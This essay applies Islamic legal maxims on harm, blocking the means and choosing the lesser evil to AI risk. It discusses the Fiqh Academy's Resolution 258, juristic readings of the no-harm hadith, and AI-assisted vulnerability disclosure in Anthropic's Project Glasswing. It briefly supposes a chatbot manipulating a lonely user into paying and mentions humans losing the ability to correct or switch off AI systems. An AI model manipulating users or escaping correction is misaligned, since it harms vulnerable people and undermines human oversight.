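# Islamic legal maxims on harm and blocking the means, applied to AI risk

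## How Muslim jurists judge a new technology

Islamic jurisprudence, or fiqh, is the human effort to work out God's law, and the body of rulings it has produced. Muslims distinguish it from the sharia, the divine law itself, which they hold to be beyond error. Fiqh is the work of jurists, who disagree and can be wrong. Whether Muslims may build or use a new technology is a question of fiqh. Jurists debated this question about the telegraph and the loudspeaker in the last century, and they are now debating it about artificial intelligence.

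Muslim jurists' two best-known tools for dealing specifically with danger are the saying "no harm and no reciprocating harm", which Muslims attribute to the Prophet Muhammad, and blocking the means, or forbidding a lawful act because it leads to something harmful or forbidden. Jurists developed these tools with wells, boundary walls and credit sales in mind. The question of whether anyone can use them to decide when an AI system is too dangerous to build is newer.

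### Sources, maxims and rulings

Sunni jurists generally recognise four sources of law: the Quran; the Sunna, the Prophet's example as recorded in reports of his words and deeds (hadith); the consensus of jurists; and analogy, which means extending a known ruling to a new case where the reason for the ruling also applies. Shi'i jurists of the Ja'fari school replace analogy with reason and add their imams' teaching to the Prophet's.

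A school (madhhab) is a tradition of legal method. Four Sunni schools survive, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and jurists still cite a fifth, the literalist Zahiri school. All five accept the Quran and the Sunna, but they disagree about how far a jurist may reason beyond these texts when they don't address a question, as is usually the case with a new technology.

A legal maxim comes between a source and a ruling. Yılmaz, in *Legal Maxims in Ottoman Law (Literature and Functions)*, defines maxims as concise propositions whose principles cover many different issues. For example, in the Quran (6:119) God tells believers that He has set out in detail what He forbids them, except where need compels them. From this source and similar texts, jurists drew the maxim "necessity renders the impermissible permissible", which the Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organisation, gives as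 a typical example. A jurist can then give a ruling to a particular person, such as telling a starving traveller with nothing else to eat that he may eat carrion.

Jurists have already applied the same maxim to AI. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026) is a Malay-language review of 33 papers that jurists wrote for a meeting in Doha. According to the review, two of these jurists would ordinarily forbid a robot that fully imitates a human being, but both make an exception for medicine, security and military work on grounds of necessity.

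Legal principles are as old as Islamic law, but the Yaqeen Institute dates the study of maxims as a separate field to some centuries after the Prophet. Mert (2016) finds the most concise expression of the maxims in the Mejelle, a civil code that an Ottoman commission drew up between 1869 and 1876, following the Hanafi school. The drafters placed 99 general principles at the front and the detailed rules in the books that followed. That order is convenient for readers but can mislead them about where the authority lies, because a maxim is a generalisation from rulings and has exceptions. A jurist who declines to apply one may only be pointing to an exception, which is far less serious than declining to follow a clear verse of the Quran.

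Jurists classify each act they rule on as obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked or forbidden. They hold that the law behind these rulings exists to protect five essentials: religion, life, intellect, progeny and wealth.

### Who rules

A mufti is a jurist who answers legal questions, and each answer is called a fatwa. The thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi, cited in Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, compared the mufti to a translator who renders a patron's speech for people who do not understand it. Unlike a judge's verdict, which binds the parties to a case, a fatwa is not legally binding, and the person who asked for it may accept or reject it. Shi'i practice is stricter, since each believer chooses a senior jurist (a marja') and then has a religious duty to follow that jurist's fatwas.

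Anyone with enough learning could once act as a mufti, but institutions now do much of the work. *Competing Models of Fatwa Authority* (Iskandar and Sofuoğlu, 2026) compares two ways of organizing them. Turkey gives the task to a state body, the Presidency of Religious Affairs, or Diyanet, founded in 1924. The Diyanet tells the public that its fatwas are not enforceable. Indonesia has several rival bodies, including the Indonesian Ulema Council, Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah, which often give different answers to the same question. Turkey's system produces consistent guidance but gives muftis somewhat less independence. This could matter for AI, because a government that pays its muftis may also be investing in the technology.

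Fatwa bodies usually answer questions about particular uses of AI rather than ruling on AI as such, as two rulings by Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, illustrate. Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports that the office forbade Muslims to rely entirely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran, because the results might be conjecture or error. The office also allows employers to monitor staff with AI, provided that they warn employees in advance and watch only their work, according to SceneNow's *Dar Al-Ifta Approves AI Monitoring at Work Under Conditions*.

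Rulings on AI as such come only from the collective academies, where jurists from many countries deliberate together. The most prominent is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, an organ of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), the intergovernmental body of Muslim-majority states. A 1981 summit in Mecca resolved to create it, according to its *History of the Academy*. Under the academy's statute, each member state nominates one jurist to the council, membership must reflect the different schools, and the council decides by majority vote.

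In May 2025 the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy declared its own resolutions a "supreme" sharia reference for OIC states and for Muslim communities worldwide. *Academy News* (2025) prints the declaration in full, as part of a resolution on Islamic finance. The declaration has no legal force, and no body's rulings bind all Muslims. A parliament may write an Academy resolution into law and a national fatwa office may adopt it, but either may also ignore it.

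### The presumption of permissibility

When no text mentions a thing, most jurists presume it is permitted. Haddad, in *An Accepted Orthodox Principle?*, quotes the Shafi'i wording of this maxim from the fifteenth-century scholar al-Suyuti: "The default status of things is indifference until the proof indicates prohibition". Indifference here is the middle of the five values and describes an act that earns neither reward nor blame. Haddad reports that most Hanafis agree, though one well-known Hanafi author preferred to suspend judgment until the law decides.

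Suspension is one of two classical alternatives to presuming that things are permitted. The study *The Legal Presumption Regarding Things between Permissibility, Prohibition, and Suspension* compares it with the other, which presumes that things are forbidden. The choice of default determines who must provide evidence. If permission is the default, anyone who wants to forbid a technology must bring evidence against it, and its makers may continue until then. If prohibition is the default, the makers need the evidence, while suspension favors neither side.

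Jurists also draw on the verse about necessity to argue for permission. They reason that if God has set out in detail what He forbids, anything not among the prohibitions remains permitted, and a mere guess is not enough to prohibit it. They also cite verse 17:15, where God says that He does not punish a people before sending them a messenger, and they take the messenger to stand for clear proof.

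The presumption of permissibility applies only to worldly affairs. *Islamic Legal Maxims and Ḥalāl–Ḥarām* (2026) explains that the presumption is reversed for worship, where a practice needs positive evidence before anyone may adopt it. An AI system that drafts contracts would therefore be presumed permissible, while one that led a congregation in prayer would not.

The other limit matters more for questions of danger. Many jurists state the presumption in two halves, with useful things permissible by default and harmful things forbidden by default. On that version, someone who shows that a thing is harmful does not have to outweigh the presumption of permissibility, because it never applied to that thing. But almost everything worth arguing about, including AI, is both useful and harmful, and a jurist cannot tell from the two halves which default applies to it.

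The presumption that a new technology is permissible belongs to a wider form of reasoning called istishab, which presumes that an existing state of affairs continues until evidence shows a change. At its 2025 session, the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy set conditions for using istishab. The jurist must have searched with full effort and be reasonably certain that no contrary evidence exists. Applied to AI, these conditions would mean that a mufti could not rely on the presumption to declare a powerful system permissible without asking what engineers know about its failures.

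### Resolution 258

The council turned to AI itself at the same session, which met in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025. The outcome was the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a text of about a page. In it the council describes AI as a technology of programs and machines that simulate human intelligence, and credits it with many benefits, "though it is not without potential harms". It then holds that both developing and using AI are permissible by default, on six conditions:

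1. The purpose of the AI, its use, its funding and its outcomes must all be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not involve threats to the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

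Two recommendations follow, one for a study of whether AI could have legal personality and one for specialist symposia on AI's development and ethics.

The council starts from the majority presumption, but its second condition is hard to interpret. Nearly every technology harms somebody, so if "prevent harm" means that AI must cause none, almost no AI system would be permitted. If it means only that benefits must exceed harms, many dangerous systems would be permitted, and jurists would need a way to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster. The council did not choose between these readings or say how grave or how likely a harm must be to override the permission.

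The fifth condition comes closest to the idea of risk, since a threat is a harm that has not happened yet. But it has the same gap, because any capable system poses some threat to somebody's security, and the council did not say how likely a harm must be before it counts as a threat.

The council also left the burden of proof uncertain. It made permission the default, which puts the burden on whoever objects, but it also made benefit and safety conditions of that permission, so objectors can reply that the developer must first show that the system meets them. The text supports either reading, and the choice between them decides the case for a system whose dangers nobody can yet measure.

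The resolution on AI is short, and the other resolutions from that session are no more exact. The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy did say that a digital game must not harm the five essentials: religion, self, intellect, wealth and progeny. It gave no such list for AI, and neither resolution sets a threshold for harm.

The background papers help to explain the gap. Ashaari and colleagues counted eight of the 33 on whether an AI system can have legal capacity (nearly all their authors thought it cannot), six on who is responsible for what it does, and seven on who pays compensation. Two authors compared AI to a riding animal, so that the owner or operator pays for the damage, as a rider pays for what the animal tramples. This work is careful, but it concerns what happens after an injury. A rule about who pays gives little guidance on whether to allow a technology at all, and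 it is no use when an injury leaves nobody to pay or be paid.

One contributor, Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, came nearer to prevention. He listed AI's benefits and harms and proposed blocking the means as one of the theories that should govern it, with digital harm and crime in mind. Fazal, who analyses Allam's paper, objects that jurists like Allam treat AI as a neutral tool and judge only how people use it. Fazal is concerned with capitalism and the platform economy, but the objection also applies to safety, because a jurist who asks only about a user's purpose will miss a danger that comes from the system itself.

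### Present harms and feared harms

Some harms from AI have already happened. The clearest examples are deepfakes and voice cloning, which fraudsters use to copy a person's face or voice and deceive others. Ashaari and colleagues treat this as a present problem and hold that such imitation breaches the law once it replaces someone's identity or obscures the truth. A jurist who wants to forbid it can point to its victims as the evidence needed to overcome the presumption of permissibility.

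Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, is a feared harm. People might, for example, hand more and more decisions to AI systems and later find that they cannot correct those systems or switch them off. Nobody can point to a victim of such an event. A jurist would have only arguments, expert opinion and smaller failures that might or might not point the same way, and would have to decide whether such evidence can defeat a presumption that a guess cannot. This case differs from one with known victims in its evidence rather than in the size of the harm, since the feared harm would be far larger.

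The Doha papers offer little help with catastrophic AI risk. Most of their authors wrote about "AI" without separating narrow systems, built for one task, from artificial general intelligence, which could match human thinking in every area. Ashaari and colleagues call this the papers' main weakness, but they also set general intelligence aside as philosophy and assumption about the future. Their division is already out of date, because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, does far more than the spam filters and basic chatbots they give as examples of narrow AI. Ashaari and colleagues report no ruling on catastrophic risk from any of the 33 authors, and the council issued none.

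## What counts as harm: the "no harm" hadith

Resolution 258 permits the use of AI only if harm is prevented, but the council did not define harm. To define it, jurists usually begin with the Prophet's saying "no harm and no reciprocating harm" (*la darar wa la dirar*), which they also use as a legal maxim, the no-harm maxim. The Prophet defined neither *darar* nor *dirar*, and jurists disagree about what each word means and what the saying as a whole does.

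### The chain of transmission

Every hadith comes with a chain of transmission, a list of the people who passed it on. Scholars grade a hadith largely by whether each person in the chain was reliable and had met the one before. The no-harm saying appears in the *Muwatta* of Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century jurist whose followers formed the Maliki school. According to Hadith Unlocked's *Harm must not be caused nor reciprocated*, Malik received it from Amr ibn Yahya al-Mazini, who received it from his father, who attributed it to the Prophet. This chain names no Companion (someone who knew the Prophet in person), so it is missing a link between the father and the Prophet.

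The ninth-century compiler Ibn Majah recorded two chains that do reach a Companion, and critics have found fault with both. The chain in *Sunan Ibn Majah 2340* goes back to Ubada ibn al-Samit. The publisher Darussalam grades this version weak, and the usual objection is that the man who reported it from Ubada never met him. Abu Amina Elias (2011), in *Hadith on Law*, records that the twentieth-century critic al-Albani nevertheless graded it authentic. The chain in *Sunan Ibn Majah, Hadith 2341* goes back to the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas through Jabir al-Ju'fi, whom many Sunni critics distrusted. Sunnah.global's *There should be no harm or reciprocal harm* grades another version, from the Companion Abu Sa'id al-Khudri, "hasan" (good), one step below authentic.

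Defenders of the hadith, including the thirteenth-century Shafi'i scholar al-Nawawi, argue that its several imperfect chains of transmission support one another. The dispute over its authenticity seldom decides a case. In *No Harm, No Harassment*, a study of Islamic medical ethics, Sachedina reports that jurists of different schools accept the saying as the Prophet's, partly because its meaning fits the rest of the law. It is harder to determine how much a jurist can infer from such a short saying.

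Ibn Majah placed the "no harm" hadith in a chapter on people who build something on their own land that harms a neighbour, which hints at the hadith's scope.

### Samura's palm tree

The best-known case of this kind concerns Samura ibn Jundub, who owned palm trees in another man's garden in Medina. In *Sunan Abi Dawud 3636*, the garden's owner lives there with his family, and Samura's visits to his trees distress him. The owner offers to buy or exchange the trees, and Samura refuses. The Prophet proposes the same terms, then asks Samura to give the trees up in return for a reward, and Samura refuses again. The Prophet calls him a nuisance and tells the owner to uproot the trees.

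The Shi'i version has a single tree and more bargaining. The Prophet offers up to ten palm trees elsewhere, then a tree in paradise, and finally has the palm uprooted and tells Samura to plant it wherever he likes. He also says a form of the no-harm saying directly to Samura, which he does not do in the Sunni version. In *Story 31 Date Palm*, a retelling by the Iranian scholar Murtada Mutahhari, the Prophet first asks Samura only to seek permission before entering.

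Samura had a right to visit his own trees, but his visits harmed a family's privacy. Nobody was injured or lost money. The Prophet tried milder remedies before he ordered the uprooting, and in the Shi'i version Samura still owned the tree afterwards.

Sachedina uses the story to explain a conflict between the no-harm maxim and an owner's right to do as he pleases with his property. If the owner acts for no good reason, or just for amusement, the maxim takes precedence. If restraint would hurt the owner's interests, jurists tend to uphold his right. When either choice would hurt somebody, they have to weigh the two interests, and some still favour the owner.

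An AI developer would usually have a better case than Samura, since stopping a useful product loses the company money and deprives its customers of a service. The story is therefore strong authority against a developer who could easily remove a harm but refuses, for example by keeping a feature that lets strangers make nude images of real people. It is weaker authority against a developer whose product nobody knows how to make safe, and a jurist would also need the maxims for ranking harms in that case.

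### Two words for harm

*Darar* and *dirar* come from the same Arabic root. The difference between them is quite uncertain, though English translations don't show this. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah's *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims* sorts opinions on the difference into six readings.

| Basis of the reading | *Darar* | *Dirar* |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Harm | The same thing, repeated for emphasis |
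| Number | A single harm | Several harms |
| Sequence | Harming someone first | Harming someone in return |
| Intention | Harm without intent | Deliberate harm |
| Grammar | The noun | The act of harming |
| Benefit | Harm that also brings a benefit | Harm from which nobody benefits |

Many scholars reject the reading based on emphasis because they prefer to give each word in a text its own meaning. The choice of reading matters less because the Prophet ruled out what both words describe. Under the reading based on intention, the maxim would still apply to a developer who caused harm by accident, and under the reading based on benefit, it would still apply to one who profited from the harm.

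The reading based on sequence also limits retaliation. If a man opens a window that overlooks the women's rooms next door, the neighbour may demand a remedy but may not open a window overlooking the man's house in return. By the same reasoning, an AI company could seek compensation from a rival that stole its model but could not sabotage the rival's systems in revenge.

Al-Anazi (2026), in *The Rule of Harm and Its Applications to AI Crimes*, adds a meaning of *dirar* based on a related Arabic verb for compelling someone. In this sense, *dirar* includes pressing people until they have no real choice. Al-Anazi considers this meaning central to judging the pressure AI systems can put on people. An example might be a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user into paying to continue a conversation.

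### When a harm is serious enough for the law

If every annoyance counted as harm, neighbours could forbid each other almost anything. Muhsin and colleagues adopt a definition by the contemporary scholar Ahmad Mawafi, for whom harm is a violation of a legitimate interest through infringement of rights, abuse of power or negligence. They then give four conditions that a harm must meet before the law takes notice of it:

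- It must be real.
- It must be excessive.
- It must result from infringement, arbitrary conduct or negligence.
- It must damage a legitimate interest that belongs to the person harmed.

*Harm Must Be Eliminated* (Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah), a shorter version of the study, cites older legal works for the first three conditions but only Mawafi for the requirement of a legitimate interest.

Voice-cloning fraud meets all four conditions: the victim's savings are gone, the loss is serious, the fraudster caused it by deceit, and the money belonged to the victim. A translator who loses clients to a cheaper AI service has a much weaker claim. The loss may be as real and as large, but ordinary competition is not wrongful, and the translator did not own the clients.

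Jurists also need a way to decide what is excessive, and Sachedina explains that they rely largely on custom. If people in a society do not ordinarily regard something as harmful, a jurist cannot forbid it under the no-harm maxim, although revelation can still settle the matter. Custom is a reasonable guide to smoke, noise and overlooking windows, with which people have centuries of experience, but it is less useful for AI because a society may adopt a system long before it agrees on whether the effects are harmful. Some scholars count emotional distress as harm, so the maxim could cover the effects of an abusive chatbot even where nobody has lost property.

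Jurists got much of their practice with these questions from disputes about buildings. *Damages in Islamic Law* (Benmira and Kahera, 1998) studies Maliki muftis in the Maghrib, the western part of the Islamic world, between the ninth and fifteenth centuries. These muftis based fatwas about homes and the space around them on the no-harm hadith, and had to use their own reasoning where the Quran and the Sunna were not explicit. Both masons and judges wrote the handbooks on walls, light and roads, so people who knew how buildings fail helped shape the rules.

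A modern Moroccan case shows how such a harm can be proved in court. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises a Court of Cassation ruling about damage from a carpenter's business. The lower courts had ordered its removal after an inspection showed that the damage was "unusual", a test close to the jurists' requirement that harm be excessive. The higher court accepted the inspection as sufficient proof. This is a state court ruling rather than a fatwa, but like the old building disputes, it depends on a harm that an inspector could go and see. Few judges could inspect an AI model in this way, and a flaw in it might affect millions of people slightly instead of one neighbour badly.

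### Six steps for dealing with a harm

Muhsin and colleagues arrange the harm maxims into a sequence for anyone who has to make a decision:

1. Check that the harm meets the four conditions.
2. Try to prevent it, remove it if prevention fails, and limit it if removal is impossible.
3. While prevention is still possible, neither cause harm nor return it, prevent as much of it as you can, and put this ahead of gaining a benefit.
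4. Once the harm has happened, remove it without putting an equal or greater harm in its place, however long people have tolerated it.
5. If nobody can remove the harm completely, limit it by using the maxims for ranking harms.
6. Choose the course that does the least harm, and do not treat necessity as cancelling other people's rights.

The sequence is their own, although the maxims in it are older. They illustrate it mainly with examples from medicine, but it applies easily to AI. If a company runs a model on its own servers and the model starts to leak personal data, the company can withdraw it. If the company has published the model's files, strangers hold copies that nobody can recall, so the damage can only be limited. A jurist who followed the sequence would therefore want much more care before the company published the files.

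The first step of the sequence admits only real harms, but "real" must include harms that people have good reason to expect. The next two steps deal with harms that have not happened yet, and nobody would reach them if the first step admitted only harms that had already happened. Muhsin and colleagues also approve of restrictions that come before any loss. The Quran forbids people to put a child in charge of property, since the child might lose it, and judges restrict an insolvent debtor to protect the creditors. How probable a harm has to be is a separate dispute.

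### What the sentence does

Shi'i jurists have paid close attention to the grammar of the whole sentence. Read literally, "no harm" denies that harm exists, but harm does exist, so the Prophet must have meant something else. Sachedina lists three proposals: that the sentence forbids harm, that it forbids harm without compensation, and that God wishes no harm to His creatures, from Himself or from other people.

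Shi'i scholars usually associate the main positions with particular jurists. Murtada Ansari, in the nineteenth century, took the sentence to cancel rulings that cause harm. Shaykh al-Shari'a Isfahani, a generation or two later, took it as a prohibition on harming. Ruhollah Khomeini, who later led the Iranian revolution, took it as a governmental order. All three died before modern AI existed, so the consequences for developers described below are applications of their readings, not rulings they gave.

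Ansari reads the hadith to mean that God has made no law that harms people, so a ruling that is normally valid lapses where it would cause harm. Sachedina's example is the duty to seek medical treatment, which lapses if the treatment would make the patient worse. For an AI developer, the ruling most likely to lapse is the owner's freedom to use property at will. A contract might also stop being binding, so a hospital that had agreed to use a diagnostic system for five years could abandon it if it began to endanger patients.

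Cancelling a ruling does not by itself create a new one, however. The developer would lose the defence of having acted within its rights, but a court might still need some other rule to impose a penalty or award damages. Sachedina reports that some Shi'i jurists argue that a person who causes harm cannot use a general rule of non-liability to escape paying for it, which closes part of this gap.

Isfahani's reading applies more directly to individuals. If the hadith means "do not harm", an engineer who knowingly helps to release a harmful system commits a sin, even if the employer ordered it and the company holds a licence. But not every sin is a matter for the courts. The company's contracts could remain valid, and the state would need another basis for closing the company.

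Khomeini's reading fits the end of Samura's story best. A private adviser could have told Samura that he was doing wrong, but only a ruler could have had his tree uprooted. If the Prophet was speaking as a ruler, the "no harm" sentence belongs to the law of government, and a modern state that claims similar authority could order a developer to withdraw a model even if no ordinary ruling forbade it. This gives the public the strongest remedy of the three, but only if the government is willing to act, so it would be of little use against the government's own AI project.

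The proposal about compensation seems the most lenient toward developers, since a company could comply by paying for every injury. But it is severe when payment is impossible. Sachedina reports that some Shi'i jurists forbid all harm but insist above all on avoiding harms for which the victim cannot be compensated. Applied to AI, this would condemn causing a disaster that killed both the victims and the heirs who might have claimed compensation on their behalf. However, a developer could reply that building a system that might cause such a disaster is a different act.

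### Is exposure to a risk already a harm?

*From Remedial to Preventive Justice*, by Semida, Al-Rawe and colleagues (2026), rejects that reply. They argue that responsibility in Islamic law extends to exposing others to risk, whether or not damage follows. They contrast this with the older civil law derived from the French code of 1804, under which liability began only when damage occurred. They argue that waiting for damage works badly when money cannot repair it, as with a burned forest or altered genes, and also in cases involving AI, because a victim may be unable to prove years later which act caused the injury.

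Semida and colleagues' best classical evidence is a rule that lets a judge stop an owner from demolishing a wall or causing a leak if this is certain or likely to do a neighbour serious harm. The rule shows that jurists were willing to act before damage occurred, but not that the neighbour could claim compensation at that point. Semida and colleagues also say that the fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist Ibn Rajab based liability on the risk of harm as well as its occurrence, but they cite a modern handbook for this, not Ibn Rajab's own work.

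There are good reasons to require actual harm before anyone pays compensation. Compensation restores what a person has lost, and someone who was only endangered has lost nothing. Nearly every activity also carries some risk. A baker's oven may set fire to the street, and if that possibility counted as harm, the no-harm maxim would forbid baking and so much else that little would remain of the presumption that worldly things are permissible.

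These objections are much weaker against an order to stop. Muhsin and colleagues note that the law bars unqualified doctors from practising because they endanger the public. The ban applies before any patient dies, even if the doctor intends no harm. A developer who releases a powerful system without testing it resembles such a doctor. The comparison is limited, though, because people can judge an unqualified doctor against a known standard of competence, while engineers are still working out what competent testing would involve for the most capable AI systems.

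Al-Anazi in effect combines a duty to prevent harm with liability for harm that has happened. The person who owns or controls an AI system pays for the damage it does if they were at fault, for example by ignoring the machine's warning signals. Al-Anazi supports this with the maxim that whoever takes the gain bears the loss. Even before any harm occurs, organisations must keep their systems secure and up to date, and failing to provide protection they could have provided is already negligence. On this account, the risk is evidence of fault, but the payment depends on the damage done.

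Al-Anazi also applies the harm maxims to self-driving cars, which people already use. Citing accidents in which these cars lost their brakes, left the road or caught fire, Al-Anazi rules out their unrestricted use until they match human judgment in emergencies, because nobody may relieve the hardship of driving by creating a danger to life. But human drivers also kill people, and Al-Anazi does not compare the two death rates. A car that handled some emergencies worse than a person, yet killed fewer people overall, would fail Al-Anazi's test. The article should also be read with some caution, because two passages open with what appears to be a chatbot's offer of a rewritten paragraph.

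Someone could also argue that the fear a risk causes is itself an actual harm, even before any disaster. Samura's neighbour suffered because he never knew when Samura would walk in, and scholars who count emotional distress as harm might say that people who live with a danger they cannot control are harmed too. But this would make the law depend on how frightened people are, and the public may be more or less afraid of a system than its danger warrants.

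Semida and colleagues propose a clause for Arab civil codes that avoids the question of whether risk is harm. A judge faced with "an imminent or unlawful threat" could order precautions, require someone to act or to stop, and impose fines until they obeyed. Consumer and environmental associations could bring such cases before anyone was hurt. Neither they nor Al-Anazi discuss catastrophic AI risk, but the clause's wording suggests that critics of an AI laboratory would usually have to argue that the threat was unlawful, because they could rarely prove that a catastrophe was imminent. They would therefore need to show that the laboratory was negligent in creating the threat.

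## Choosing between harms when one is unavoidable

The no-harm maxim is easiest to apply when someone can remove a harm without causing another, but often nobody can. The captain of a ship in a storm may have to lose either the cargo or the crew, and a surgeon may have to amputate a patient's leg to save the patient's life. Jurists developed a group of subordinate maxims for such cases.

### The maxims in the Mejelle

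The Mejelle includes six of these maxims. The table gives the wording of each in *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English version based on the work of C. A. Hooper, with a traditional example. The example of the physician comes from the Mejelle's drafters, the example of the thief from Kamali's *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2006), and the others from Muhsin and colleagues.

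| Article | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | "An injury cannot be removed by the commission of a similar injury" | In a famine, a starving man may not give his food to someone as hungry as he is. |
| 26 | "A private injury is tolerated in order to ward off a public injury" | The authorities ban an incompetent physician from practising. |
| 27 | "Severe injury is removed by lesser injury" | Sailors throw cargo overboard to save the people on the ship. |
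| 28 | Of two evils, "the greater is avoided by the commission of the lesser" | In the Quran, Moses' companion Khidr damages a boat so that a king who seizes sound boats will leave it alone. |
| 29 | "The lesser of two evils is preferred" | The Prophet let a Bedouin finish urinating in the mosque, because interrupting him could have spread the dirt. |
| 31 | "Injury is removed as far as possible" | A householder who can stop a thief with a stick may not use a sword. |

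Articles 27 to 29 differ very little. Muhsin and colleagues treat them as one maxim in several wordings, so an example of one article also illustrates the others. They add that accepting the lesser harm can be a duty. Al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1111, held that someone who can save a life only by drinking alcohol must drink it.

Article 31 has two sides. Muhsin and colleagues take it as a demand to prevent as much harm as one can, while Kamali's thief shows that it also limits how much force a person may use. Under article 33, a hungry man who eats someone else's bread must still pay for it later. (Article 30, which puts averting harm before securing benefit, concerns a different choice.)

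The drafters warned that a judge may not rule on these maxims alone, without more explicit authority. This is a serious obstacle to applying them to AI, where explicit authority is rare. Muhsin and colleagues disagree, and would let a qualified jurist rule on a maxim if it rests on the Quran and the Sunna, contradicts neither and closely fits the case.

### How jurists rank harms

To find the lesser of two harms, a jurist first asks which interest each one damages. The five essentials rank highest, followed by needs, which spare people hardship, and then embellishments, such as good manners. Muhsin and colleagues class truthfulness as an embellishment, so a man may lie to protect himself in battle. Among the essentials, they rank religion first, followed by life, progeny, intellect and wealth. But they apply the scheme inconsistently, counting wealth as an essential in this ranking and as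 a need when they discuss the cargo.

The number of people affected also matters, as article 26 shows. So does severity, since losing an infected limb is a smaller harm than dying. Jurists address reversibility mainly through compensation. Muhsin and colleagues require payment when a private person suffers a permanent harm for the public's sake, and some Shi'i jurists are especially anxious to avoid harms that nobody can compensate. Jurists also consider certainty. Article 74 of the Mejelle gives no weight to "mere supposition", and Muhsin and colleagues would accept a risk of one in a million.

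These criteria can conflict. Suppose one course will certainly cost a million people a little money, and the other carries a small chance of killing ten people. Severity and the interest at stake favour protecting the ten, while number and certainty favour protecting the million. The maxim "Choose the lesser evil" does not settle the case, because the dispute is over which evil is the lesser. The Mejelle's drafters did not rank the criteria, and Muhsin and colleagues rank only the interests.

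Jurists can disagree even when the harms are equal. Muhsin and colleagues describe a man whose captors will kill him unless he jumps off a cliff, which would also kill him. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, said he may choose. His pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani said he should not jump, because jumping resembles suicide. They disagree about whether it matters who causes the death. Muhsin and colleagues side with the pupils, but they also hold that inaction can be a harm, as when a merchant hoards food, and that neglecting to remove a harm amounts to endorsing it.

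### Publishing the flaws that AI finds

Software flaws that let attackers break in are a good test of these maxims because every way of handling them may hurt somebody. The program's maintainers, often volunteers, write a patch that users then have to install. Publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps defenders protect themselves but also shows attackers where to strike. Withholding it leaves users exposed to any attacker who finds it independently.

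There is no known fatwa on this question. *Analisis Kaedah Fiqh tentang Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) menurut Pandangan Pakar Muslim* (Omar, Muhamad Mahir and Mat Saad, 2024) includes the maxim about tolerating the lesser harm among those relevant to AI, but only in general terms. The analysis below therefore applies the Mejelle's maxims and is not a jurist's conclusion.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to search for flaws. It also keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that on 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, 4,866 more as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported.

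The dashboard that accompanies the ledger lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). These include the 217 repairs, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis. Nearly 4,500 reports therefore have no known patch. Not all of these describe real flaws, since Anthropic sent most of its reports without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and rejected 19, Poireault writes.

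Publishing every unpatched flaw at once would be hard to defend. Large companies might protect themselves within hours, but a small clinic with nobody to look after its computers would face many more attackers. Publication would protect the companies by endangering the clinic, which article 25 forbids if the two harms are similar.

Permanent secrecy is not much better, because it works only while nobody else finds the flaw. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), written for Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws, warns that AI has made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will discover the same one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger don't show how often outsiders find the same flaws. VulnCheck, the security firm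 that counted the ledger, misreads them in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) as evidence that the longer a flaw remains unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it first.

Article 31 supports a middle course of first telling the people who can repair the flaw and telling everyone else later. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible. The company then publishes the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or after a patch, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise. The ledger does not name the affected program until the deadline, but it contains a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic did not change the details.

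Even limited disclosure of a flaw may reveal too much. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved. A patch can also guide attackers, and Silvanovich advises defenders to assume that attackers can turn one into an attack almost immediately.

These changes have already led companies to shorten their deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic used to wait 90 days (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Google's Project Zero now allows 90 days but will move to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, 2026).

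A jurist could accept the shorter deadlines without changing any maxim. The Mejelle's drafters made a similar point about buying houses. Early jurists let a buyer inspect a single room because builders made all the rooms alike. Later jurists required the buyer to see every room because builders had begun to vary them. Both rules applied the same principle, that a buyer needs sufficient knowledge. Similarly, a 90-day wait might have been the lesser harm in 2021 and the greater one now.

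The hardest decision comes when the deadline arrives and there is still no patch:

- **Reversibility** favours waiting, because Anthropic can publish tomorrow but cannot take back what it publishes today.
- **Number** may favour publishing, if millions of users could then protect themselves.
- **The interest at stake** may favour waiting, if the users who cannot protect themselves include hospitals, since life ranks above wealth.
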